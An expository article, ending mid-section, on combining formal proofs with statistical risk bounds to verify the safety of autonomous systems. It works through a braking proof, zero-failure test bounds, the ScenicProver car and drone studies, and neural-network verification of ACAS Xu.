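# Combining Formal Proofs with Probabilistic Risk Bounds to Verify That an AI System Behaves Safely

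## What proofs and tests each show, and how they combine

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. The designers write a safety requirement (or specification), a precise statement of acceptable behaviour or outcomes. They also write a model of the system and a list of assumptions about its surroundings. A formal proof then shows, in steps a machine can check, that the model meets the requirement in every case the assumptions allow.

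Risk analysts try to estimate the residual risk, which is the probability that the system will violate the requirement in use despite all proofs and safeguards. They cannot observe this probability directly, so they infer it from tests, service records and probability models. Usually the most they can establish is a risk bound, a number that the residual risk does not exceed as long as certain assumptions hold.

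*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as a weighted average over every scenario the system might meet. Each scenario scores 1 if the outcome is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and is weighted by how often it arises. These weights are the operating distribution. Because they are part of the definition, a delivery robot running the same software has a different residual risk in a warehouse than on an icy pavement.

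Both methods have limits when applied to AI systems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, notes that testing gives no formal guarantee, while formal verification gives one but works poorly for large systems and for requirements that have no analytical form. For example, a person standing in front of a car is easy to recognize but very hard to define in terms of pixels. For robots and self-driving cars, He and colleagues propose that developers prove that the residual risk is below a threshold, rather than try to prove that every scenario is safe. The thresholds they cite range from one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects to one per billion flight hours for aircraft. It is difficult to find evidence that could establish that a system meets such a threshold.

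### A proof about braking

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Its speed is v, the gap to the obstacle is d, its brakes deliver a deceleration of at least b, and its controller checks the situation once every τ seconds. The rule is to brake fully at any check unless

d > v²/2b + vτ.

The requirement is that the car never touches the obstacle.

The proof starts from the fact that a car at speed v can stop within a distance of v²/2b. Suppose the gap is at least that long at some check. If it is longer by more than vτ, the car can keep its speed until the next check, covering a distance vτ, and still have room to stop. Otherwise the car brakes and stops within v²/2b, which is no more than the gap. So a car that starts with enough room to stop has enough room at every later check. At 20 metres per second, with b at 8 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the car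 brakes once the gap is 27 metres or less, which is the 25 metres it needs to stop plus the 2 metres it travels between checks.

This covers every speed and every gap, which no test programme could do. But the theorem involves only four quantities, and other factors can make its assumptions false. The theorem is still true when that happens, but it no longer applies to the car. If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too long, the brakes come on with only 20 to 22 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at 7 to 9 metres per second. If the road is wet and the tyres give only half the assumed deceleration, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the processor freezes for half a second, the car travels 10 metres in that time.

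A proof also doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote. If the requirement is to brake for stationary obstacles, it doesn't cover a child who runs out from between parked cars. It also doesn't rule out braking fully for a drifting plastic bag, even though the lorry behind might hit the car. Proofs belong to what the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, calls verification, which is checking whether the system meets its specification. The paper distinguishes this from validation, which is checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society.

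*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes two weaknesses in proofs about software. The first is that a person or a tool can make mistakes in a proof, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. A bridge builder allows for this gap by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software often has no equivalent of load, so there may be nothing to add a margin to. The braking rule is an exception, because its assumptions are physical and a cautious designer can set b low.

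Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was collecting figures on how often proved properties turn out false in practice.

### A run of tests without a failure

Testing starts from the real system and needs no model of its insides. Suppose the system has an unknown probability p of failing on any one use, and testers run it n times without seeing a failure. If the tests are independent, a clean run of that length has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

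(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Any failure probability above 3/n would have produced the clean run less than one time in twenty, so testers report 3/n as a 95% upper bound. Three hundred clean tests support a bound of one in 100, and 3,000 support one in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

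The derivation is simple, but it holds only under four demanding conditions. The tests must come from the operating distribution, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure over from one environment to another. The tests must also be independent, so a thousand small variations on one street scene count as far fewer than a thousand tests. Someone must recognise a failure when it happens. Finally, the system must stay the same, because a repair may introduce a new fault. Strictly, the test count restarts after every repair.

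When some tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. With k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. For k = 0 this is the calculation above. In 1,000 tests, a single failure raises the bound from 3.0 to about 4.7 per 1,000, and two failures raise it to 6.3. (Software packages often report a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit after a clean run is about 3.7/n.)

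The usual textbook error bar shrinks to zero width when a model passes every test, which would imply certainty after a handful of trials. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice and recommend the Wilson interval, a close approximation, or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass/fail data. That advice is sensible for comparing benchmark scores, but in a safety claim an optimistic error is worse than a pessimistic one. This favors Clopper-Pearson, because its intervals never miss the true value more often than their stated error rate, while the approximate ones sometimes do.

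### Confidence is not risk

A result such as "at most one failure in 1,000 uses, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities that readers often confuse. One in 1,000 is the upper bound on the system's failure rate, and 95% describes how reliable the statistical procedure is. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would be correct. This does not mean that the system is safe 95% of the time. Strictly, it also does not mean that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being right, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read confidence intervals that way. Calculating that chance requires a prior belief about the system, which the 3/n calculation does not use.

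Lowering the risk bound also takes many more extra tests than raising the confidence in it. With n clean tests, the risk bound is 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. For the same risk bound, cutting the chance that it is wrong from one in 20 to one in 1,000 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many tests, while cutting the bound itself by a factor of 50 at the same confidence takes 50 times as many.

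### One failure in a billion hours

That difficulty became notorious in civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that catastrophic failure conditions must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

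If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ, which is how long a system must run without failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

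Two papers of 1993 made this the standard argument against certifying such software by statistics. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each, and calculated that the expected wait for a single failure was 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also argued that two ways of making software more reliable don't avoid the problem. Finding and fixing bugs improves a program, but the rare bugs that remain take longer and longer to appear. Running several separately written programs that vote on each answer helps only as far as the programs fail independently. In their example, three versions run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the voting system has about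 a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100. The best-known experiment on the question, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some number of hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for as many hours again. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand must, in effect, have believed from the start that the program would run that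 long without failure, because the tests add little evidence.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought the message still held, with two qualifications. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the check that decides which runs count as failures could be trusted. They also said they had not set a universal numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance instead, meaning disciplined methods of design and checking that are more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe. These methods probably do make software better, but they don't produce a failure rate.

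### The basic inequality

If tests cannot reach such numbers and proofs leave their own assumptions unexamined, the natural step is to use each where the other is weak. The simplest way needs one line of probability. Let A be the event that all the proof's assumptions hold during a given use, and let H be harm, meaning a violation of the requirement. Harm occurs either while the assumptions hold or while at least one of them fails, so

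P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A).

The event "H and not A" is one of the ways in which "not A" can happen, so its probability is no greater than P(not A). Therefore

P(H) ≤ P(not A) + P(H and A).

The residual risk is at most the probability that the assumptions fail plus the probability of harm while they hold. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same step, which they call assumption coverage. They say an analyst can at least count every use in which an assumption fails as a system failure.

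A complete and correct proof makes P(H and A) zero, while a partial proof leaves some of that probability for tests to bound. Neither kind of proof affects P(not A). If a complete and correct proof rests on one assumption, and that assumption fails once in 1,000 uses, the bound on the risk is one in 1,000, and further work on the proof will not lower it. The true risk may be far smaller, because some failures do no damage, such as a sensor misreading on an empty road. But the proof and the failure rate are equally consistent with every failure causing a crash.

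To tighten this bound, an analyst has to learn what happens after the assumption breaks, which testers can find out by breaking it on purpose. If they inject 150 sensor faults and none leads to a collision, the 3/n rule bounds the chance of harm after a fault at one in 50, and the overall bound falls to one in 50,000. This holds only if the injected faults resemble the ones that occur in use.

Most proofs have several assumptions. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that in emergency stops the sensor misleads the controller once in 10,000, the road is too slippery once in 2,000, and the processor is late once in 100,000. The sum is 6.1 in 10,000, most of it from the road. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, which matters given the experience with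 voting programs. Multiplying the probabilities gives a much smaller number, but is valid only when someone has shown that the failures are independent.

The chances that the estimates are wrong add up in the same way. If each of the three figures is an upper bound with 95% confidence, all three are correct with at least 85% confidence. An analyst who wants 95% confidence in the total needs about 98.3% for each figure. For a figure based on n tests with no failures, that means using a bound of 4.1/n instead of 3/n.

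Showing by observation alone that an assumption fails less than once in a billion hours still takes 3 billion hours. Combining proof with testing helps when an assumption is easier to observe than an accident. For example, a fleet can measure its braking deceleration at every hard stop, while collisions are rare. Designers can also weaken an assumption so that it holds more often. Lowering b from 8 to 4 keeps the braking rule valid on many more wet roads, but the car then starts to brake at 52 metres instead of 27, which passengers may dislike.

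However, the sum leaves out the risk from any assumption that nobody wrote down. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong". Testing the whole system offers some protection, because n realistic tests without a failure bound the rate of failures from all causes at 3/n, including causes that no one thought of. This is a reason to keep testing a system after proving things about it, even if the resulting bound is modest.

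The unit of the bound also matters. By the union bound, the risk over many uses can be as large as the risk per use times the number of uses, so a bound of one in 1,000 per use gives no guarantee over 1,000 uses. Butler and Finelli calculate this for a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. A ten-hour flight contains 360,000 inputs, so to keep the risk of the flight at one in a billion, the chance of failure per input must be below about three in a million billion.

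### Four ways to join the evidence

The inequality is the crudest way to combine a proof with statistics. Engineers and researchers have developed more refined methods, either as extensions of it or as alternatives.

- They can divide the situations a system will meet, prove safety in some of them, and measure how often the others arise and how often those end badly.
- They can put the uncertainty into a probabilistic model of the system and its surroundings and compute the risk inside that model, as the research agenda called guaranteed safe AI proposes to do for advanced AI; the result is then only as good as the model.
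- They can let proofs and other design evidence set the prior belief that a system is fault-free, and update that belief on failure-free operation, which is the method of conservative Bayesian inference.
- Or they can check each action at run time and block those that break a rule or carry too much risk, so that the proof has to cover the checker and not the AI system that proposes the actions.

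## An emergency braking system and a drone, partly proved and partly tested

An engineer who proves a system safe in some situations and tests it in the rest has to combine the two kinds of evidence correctly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still treats combining formal and non-formal results in one defensible argument as an open problem. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest worked answers. It presents a software tool of the same name and applies it to a simulated car and a simulated drone.

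The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing surroundings that vary at random. A Scenic program might specify that it snows in one run out of ten and that the car ahead is anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2 metres wide. Scenic draws a starting scene with those probabilities, and a simulator plays out the run. The program therefore defines the operating distribution on which the test results depend.

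### Contracts and the evidence for them

The engineer first divides the system into components, such as sensors, a controller and brakes, and writes a contract for each. A contract states that the component guarantees one property, G, whenever another property, A, holds. For a laser distance sensor, A might be "there is no rain or snow" and G "the reading is within 10 centimetres of the true distance". A run satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true. The laser therefore satisfies this contract in a snowstorm even if its reading is wrong, so a 99% chance of satisfying the contract does not guarantee a 99% chance of an accurate reading.

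For each contract ScenicProver needs a number p, which is a lower bound on the probability that a random run satisfies the contract, and a confidence level c for that bound. The evidence can take three forms:

- **Proof.** The engineer supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If the checker accepts it, p is 1 under any operating distribution. If not, p is 0.
- **Simulation tests.** ScenicProver fixes the number of runs in advance, counts those that satisfy the contract and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.
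- **Assumption.** The engineer enters p and c by hand, relying on a manufacturer's specification, say, or on tests done elsewhere.

The output is an assurance case, a tree of the proofs, tests and assumptions behind the final number. A regulator who doubts an assumption can see which results depend on it.

### Adding up the results

Suppose a car keeps its distance as long as its sensors and its brakes both satisfy their contracts. The sensors do so with probability at least p₁ and the brakes with probability at least p₂. By the union bound,

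P(at least one contract fails) ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)
P(both contracts hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If the sensors reach 98% and the brakes 99%, the car reaches at least 97% by the union bound. If failures were independent, multiplying the two figures would give 97.02%, so the union bound is only 0.02 percentage points lower here.

The confidence levels are multiplied if the evidence for the sensor bound is independent of the evidence for the brake bound. The sum of the two bounds is certain to be correct only if both bounds are correct. If the sensor bound is correct with probability at least c₁ and the brake bound with probability at least c₂, both are correct with probability at least c₁ × c₂. Two results at 99.9% confidence therefore give a combined result at 99.8%.

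The engineer must also show that the combined contract implies the requirement for the whole system. Vin and colleagues call this step refinement. It is pure logic and leaves p and c unchanged. Software can sometimes do it automatically, and otherwise the engineer writes a Lean proof.

One advantage of this method is that changing one component doesn't invalidate all the earlier results. A new camera makes the sensor tests out of date, but the proofs about the controller remain valid. Strictly, though, a new controller requires repeating the sensor tests too, because it makes the car drive differently and the sensors may then encounter situations in different proportions. The two bounds can be added only if they refer to the same distribution of runs.

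These rules join contracts that must all hold. To join a proved region to a tested one, Vin and colleagues introduced an operation called weak merge. It takes two contracts for the same component, with assumptions A₁ and A₂, and produces a contract that applies whenever at least one assumption holds and promises at least one of the two guarantees. That is less than promising both, but nothing is lost if the two guarantees are the same. Suppose A₁ holds in a share s of all runs, the component satisfies its first contract with probability at least p₁ in those runs, and it satisfies the other with probability at least p₂ in the rest. Then the merged contract holds with probability at least

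s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂.

When a proof covers the share s, p₁ is 1 and all failures come from the remainder. Since s usually isn't known exactly, ScenicProver estimates it while testing. It draws scenes from the full distribution, counts a scene as a success without simulating it if A₁ holds, and simulates the others. It then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the combined count, so the bound accounts for the uncertainty in s. The method saves time when the starting scene shows which contract applies, as it does if the weather stays the same throughout a run.

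### The braking system

In the braking study a car follows another car and must stay more than 5 metres behind it. It has three distance sensors. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera has a small random error in all conditions. The car uses the median of the three readings. An ordinary controller sets the throttle, but a safety filter overrides it with full braking whenever the measured distance is too short. (Engineers call such an override a shield.)

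Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 10 centimetres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. They assume nothing about the camera's accuracy. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so if the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. They prove this in Lean, and also prove that the filter always brakes when it should. They assume with 99.9% confidence that a full braking command slows the car by a set amount in at least 99% of runs, which about 690 tests without a failure would support. Finally, they prove in Lean that the car stays far enough from the one ahead if the distances are accurate, the commands are correct and the brakes work.

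A wide car ahead and dry weather occur together in about 35% of runs. In those runs the sensor guarantees and the proofs cover the distance measurement, so ScenicProver spent its whole testing budget on the other 65%. For comparison, Vin and colleagues ran a baseline that tested in all conditions and made no use of the sensor guarantees. After eight hours each, the results were:

Partly covered: 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%
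Baseline: 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%

The first number in each line is the bound for distance measurement, and the second is the assumed bound for the brakes. Both totals hold with 99.8% confidence. Expressed as risk, the bound fell from 8.45% to 5.41% per run. One percentage point of each figure comes from the brakes, and sensor testing cannot reduce that part.

According to the logs from Vin and colleagues, their baseline tested only the distance measurement and took the rest of the argument from the same proofs and assumptions, although they describe it as testing the system as a whole. It therefore counted every reading more than 10 centimetres out as a failure, even if the car kept a safe distance. A test that checked the actual distance between the cars might have given a better figure than 91.55%, and perhaps better than 94.59%.

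The partly covered analysis beat the baseline's eight-hour result in only 15 minutes, mostly because of the assumption about the sensors rather than more efficient testing. In the baseline, 6.1% of the valid runs failed. At that failure rate, the baseline's bound for the car would settle near 92.9%, short of 94.59%, however long testing continued.

The logs also cast doubt on the sensor assumptions. Outside the covered conditions, 197 of 3,643 valid runs failed. If no runs failed under the covered conditions, the failure rate over all conditions would be about 3.6%, and the baseline's 3,594 valid runs would contain about 128 failures. They contained 220, far too many to be explained by chance. Both tests drew their scenes from the same Scenic program. Unless they differed in some way that the logs don't record, the simulated sensors failed to meet their guarantees in roughly 7 or 8% of the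 covered runs, and the 95.59% bound for distance measurement is too high even for the simulated car. The conflict was found only because the baseline also tested the conditions that the argument treated as safe.

The study is narrow in other ways. The final contract assumes that the car starts from rest and that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, about 19 kilometres an hour. A faster run would satisfy the contract automatically because it breaks that assumption. Each simulated sensor adds an error to the true distance, so the tests used no camera images and no trained neural network to interpret them.

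### The drone

In the other study, an inspection drone must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. It estimates its position both from satellite navigation and from a camera and motion sensors that track its movement. Under the assumed guarantees, the satellite position is accurate to within 30 centimetres when reception is good, and the camera-based position is equally accurate when the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. The drone acts on whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle. A controller limits its approach speed, lowering the limit as the gap shrinks until it reaches zero at 3.2 metres. Lean proofs cover the choice of estimate and the speed limit. Another assumed guarantee is that the drone follows its commands in moderate winds.

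The proofs and assumptions together cover about 53% of runs. Here the baseline tested the whole drone, so the comparison is cleaner. In eight hours it completed 1,752 runs without a failure, giving a lower bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. The partly covered analysis simulated 1,738 runs in the remaining conditions, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 as successes based on the proofs and assumptions. Its lower bound was 99.81% at the same confidence.

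The lack of failures is not surprising. The controller aims to stop the drone 2.2 metres short of the forbidden zone, and the largest satellite error in the simulation is 1.5 metres, so the drone has room to spare even when reception is poor.

Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took considerable time. For the drone, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. They did not have to trust the agent, because ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Writing proofs faster does not help if a contract describes the real drone wrongly.

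### How much a partial proof gains

The drone figures follow from the 3/n rule, or rather from its version for 99.9% confidence, 6.9/n. If n simulated runs in the uncovered conditions produce no failure, and proofs cover a share s of all runs, the total count is about n/(1 − s). The risk bound is therefore

(6.9/n) × (1 − s).

When a proof covers part of the conditions, the risk bound is multiplied by the share it doesn't cover. For the drone, 6.9/1,738 is 0.40%, and 47% of that is 0.19%. Subtracting this from 100% gives the reported 99.81%. The table shows the bound that the same 1,738 clean runs would support for other shares.

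| Share of runs covered | Upper bound on risk per run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 250 |
| 53% | 1 in 540 |
| 90% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 99% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 250,000 |

Halving the bound requires proofs that cover half the runs. The drone's designers could also have halved it by running the baseline for another nine hours. Halving it with proofs is worth more when each test is expensive, as with real flights. Reducing the bound a thousandfold requires proofs that cover 99.9% of runs, weighted by how often they occur. The last few per cent are likely to include the unusual weather and misleading sensor readings that are hardest to describe in a contract.

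The table also assumes that covered runs are perfectly safe, as ScenicProver does when an engineer assumes a sensor guarantee without giving it a probability. If the guarantees can fail, the basic inequality adds their failure rate to the bound. With 53% coverage, a guarantee that fails in one covered run out of 10,000 raises the drone's risk bound from 0.19% to about 0.195%. With 99.9% coverage, the same guarantee contributes about 25 times as much risk as the tested part, and the total stays near one in 10,000. To reduce the bound by a factor of a thousand, the engineer needs both the wider coverage and comparably strong evidence for every assumption behind it.

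### Errors that remain outside the simulator

He and colleagues propose a general scheme of this kind under the name "provable probabilistic safety". Developers identify a set of scenarios, Ω, in which they can prove that the system never fails. They sample scenarios from the remainder and bound the risk there. The total is acceptable if

observed failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < threshold,

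where all four quantities concern the scenarios outside Ω, scaled by how often those scenarios arise.

Sampling error is the difference between the failure rate in the simulated runs tested and the rate that unlimited runs would give. System error comes from differences between the simulated machine and the real one, such as real brakes that respond slightly later. Environment error arises because the simulator produces situations with the wrong frequencies or leaves some out.

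He and colleagues show that proving a region safe reduces only the sampling error. The other two errors come entirely from scenarios in which the system fails, because a safe scenario adds nothing to the risk, however wrong the simulator's estimate of its frequency is. A valid safety proof cannot cover a failing scenario, so extending the proved region Ω does not change either error. He and colleagues point out that extending Ω can still make both errors easier to control, because engineers then have to model only the scenarios outside it.

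ScenicProver rigorously bounds the sampling error with the Clopper-Pearson formula, but it does not bound the system or environment error. Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. If delays in the real motors caused a collision in one flight out of 100 (an invented figure), the drone's true risk would be at least 1%, and the improvement from 0.39% to 0.19% would hardly matter.

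Environment error is easier to handle when it concerns only how often known conditions occur. Suppose the drone moves to a windy site where the proofs cover 10% of runs instead of 53%. If the tests still represent the uncovered conditions fairly, the bound rises to about 0.36%, nearly the baseline figure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a more detailed correction, in which testers sort their test cases into classes and re-weight the results by the modelled probability of each class. For example, if half the tests took place in rain, and 2% of the rainy tests and none of the dry ones failed, the raw failure rate is 1%. At a site where it rains a tenth of the time, the corrected rate is 0.2%. The correction is only as good as the model of the site, and it can't account for a condition that no test included.

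System error is harder to remedy. He and colleagues suggest comparing simulated runs with real ones and adjusting the simulator where they differ, but they consider the error hard to calculate, because engineers have limited information about the real system and the differences have many causes. Data from deployed machines would help. *IDDMBSE* (2026) proposes a framework that adds run-time monitors to proofs and simulated failure rates. The monitors raise an alarm when the deployed system violates its specification, so engineers at least learn that something in the argument was wrong.

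ScenicProver also assumes that its pieces of evidence are independent. This makes almost no difference in the braking study, where multiplying 99.9% by 99.9% gives 99.8001% and the union bound gives 99.8%. The difference grows when an argument has many parts at lower confidence. Ten results at 95% give about 60% by multiplication but 50% by the union bound. A mistake that several pieces of evidence share, such as the same wrong model of rain, is more serious because it makes each stated confidence level wrong before anyone combines them.

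## Proofs and failure estimates for an aircraft collision avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. Engineers proposed letting neural networks choose its manoeuvres, whereas the braking study contained no trained neural network. Researchers have since tried both formal proofs and statistical failure estimates on the ACAS Xu networks.

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing as the next generation of the collision avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how the designers of ACAS Xu choose its advisories. They model an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the aircraft move partly at random, the instruments show their positions imperfectly, and each outcome has a penalty, which is large for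 a collision and small for an unnecessary alert. A computer finds the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a table.

Expected cost is an average weighted by probability, so the advisory with the lowest expected cost may still lead to a collision in some unlikely cases. Simulation also measures average risk. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in a collision, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one in 500,000 per encounter, and that bound would apply only to the simulated mix of encounters.

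### From a table to 45 networks

The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it using less than three megabytes. The networks can sometimes do better than the table because their output varies continuously between the situations the table lists.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

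Since the inputs are continuous, no finite number of simulations can cover them all. A network that agrees with the table at every tested point might still give a wrong advisory between those points.

### How Reluplex searches for a wrong advisory

Each network has 300 hidden rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Both cases are linear, so fixing the case for every unit turns the network into a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units with two cases each make 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

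A toy network shows why the cases matter. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums shows only that the output is at most 2. Splitting the first unit into its two cases proves the requirement. If x is positive, the second unit gives zero and the output is x. Otherwise the first unit gives zero and the output is −x. Neither exceeds 1. If x could only lie between 0 and 1, the input range would determine which unit was on, and the solver would not need to split.

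Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, searches for an input that violates the requirement. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules and fixes the violations one by one. It splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only if several repairs to that unit haven't worked. It also narrows the range of each quantity as it searches, which shows that many units are always on or always off. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the requirement.

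The table gives some of the results from 2017, counted in networks.

| Situation | Requirement | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (first variant) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead (second variant) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
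| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 counterexamples in the fourth row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was wrong. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real defect, because the network's output did not match the table it was meant to imitate. Engineers had already noticed this in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

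The 41 proofs in the third row took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Computing time depends heavily on the size of the input region the proof must cover. In another experiment, Katz and colleagues tested whether the advisory stayed the same for every input within a given distance of a single point. For one such point, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1, because more units can switch between on and off in a larger region. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case.

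### What verifiers can handle now

Those running times are long out of date. Developers of such tools compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results list 13 tools, three of which settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tools use a graphics processor to compute ranges of values through the network layer by layer, and split the problem into cases where the ranges are too wide.

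Verification tools also work on much larger networks. For all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, one tool proved that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture could not change the classifier's answer. Each proof covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The organisers filled the hardest set with difficult queries about smaller image classifiers, and the best tool settled 38 of the 60.

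The competition also provides something close to the figures Littlewood and Strigini found missing on how often proved properties turn out false. The winning tool settled 3,164 queries correctly in the main track and got one wrong. The tool in fourth place settled 2,637 correctly and gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. These error counts may be too low, because the organisers usually notice a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of image queries, one tool reported 200 proofs and the next best reported 123, and the scores don't show whether the extra 77 are correct.

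Rounding is one cause of error, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and the results may differ near the boundary of a requirement. Katz and colleagues warned that their solver used rounded arithmetic and so could not guarantee its answers. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks the proofs in ScenicProver.

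### From a correct advisory to a safe flight

Even a flawless proof may establish only that one of these networks outputs "strong right" whenever a nearby intruder approaches from the left, not that a strong right turn avoids a collision. That depends on whether the sensors locate the intruder correctly, how fast the drone turns, what the intruder does, and which advisories the other networks give over the next few seconds. Katz and colleagues left this question open and suggested combining their method with an earlier proof about the flight itself.

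Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had published that proof in 2015, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. It concerns the version of ACAS X that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory or keeps the old one, the pilot accelerates, and the aircraft move. If the encounter starts in a defined safe region, and every new advisory is in the safe region for the situation when it is issued, the aircraft never collide, however many cycles follow.

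The safe region comes from a geometric model of the encounter. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) explains that the model represents the encounter from the side and surrounds the aircraft with a zone shaped like a hockey puck. An aircraft that follows an advisory flies along a parabola while its climb rate changes, then along a straight line. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

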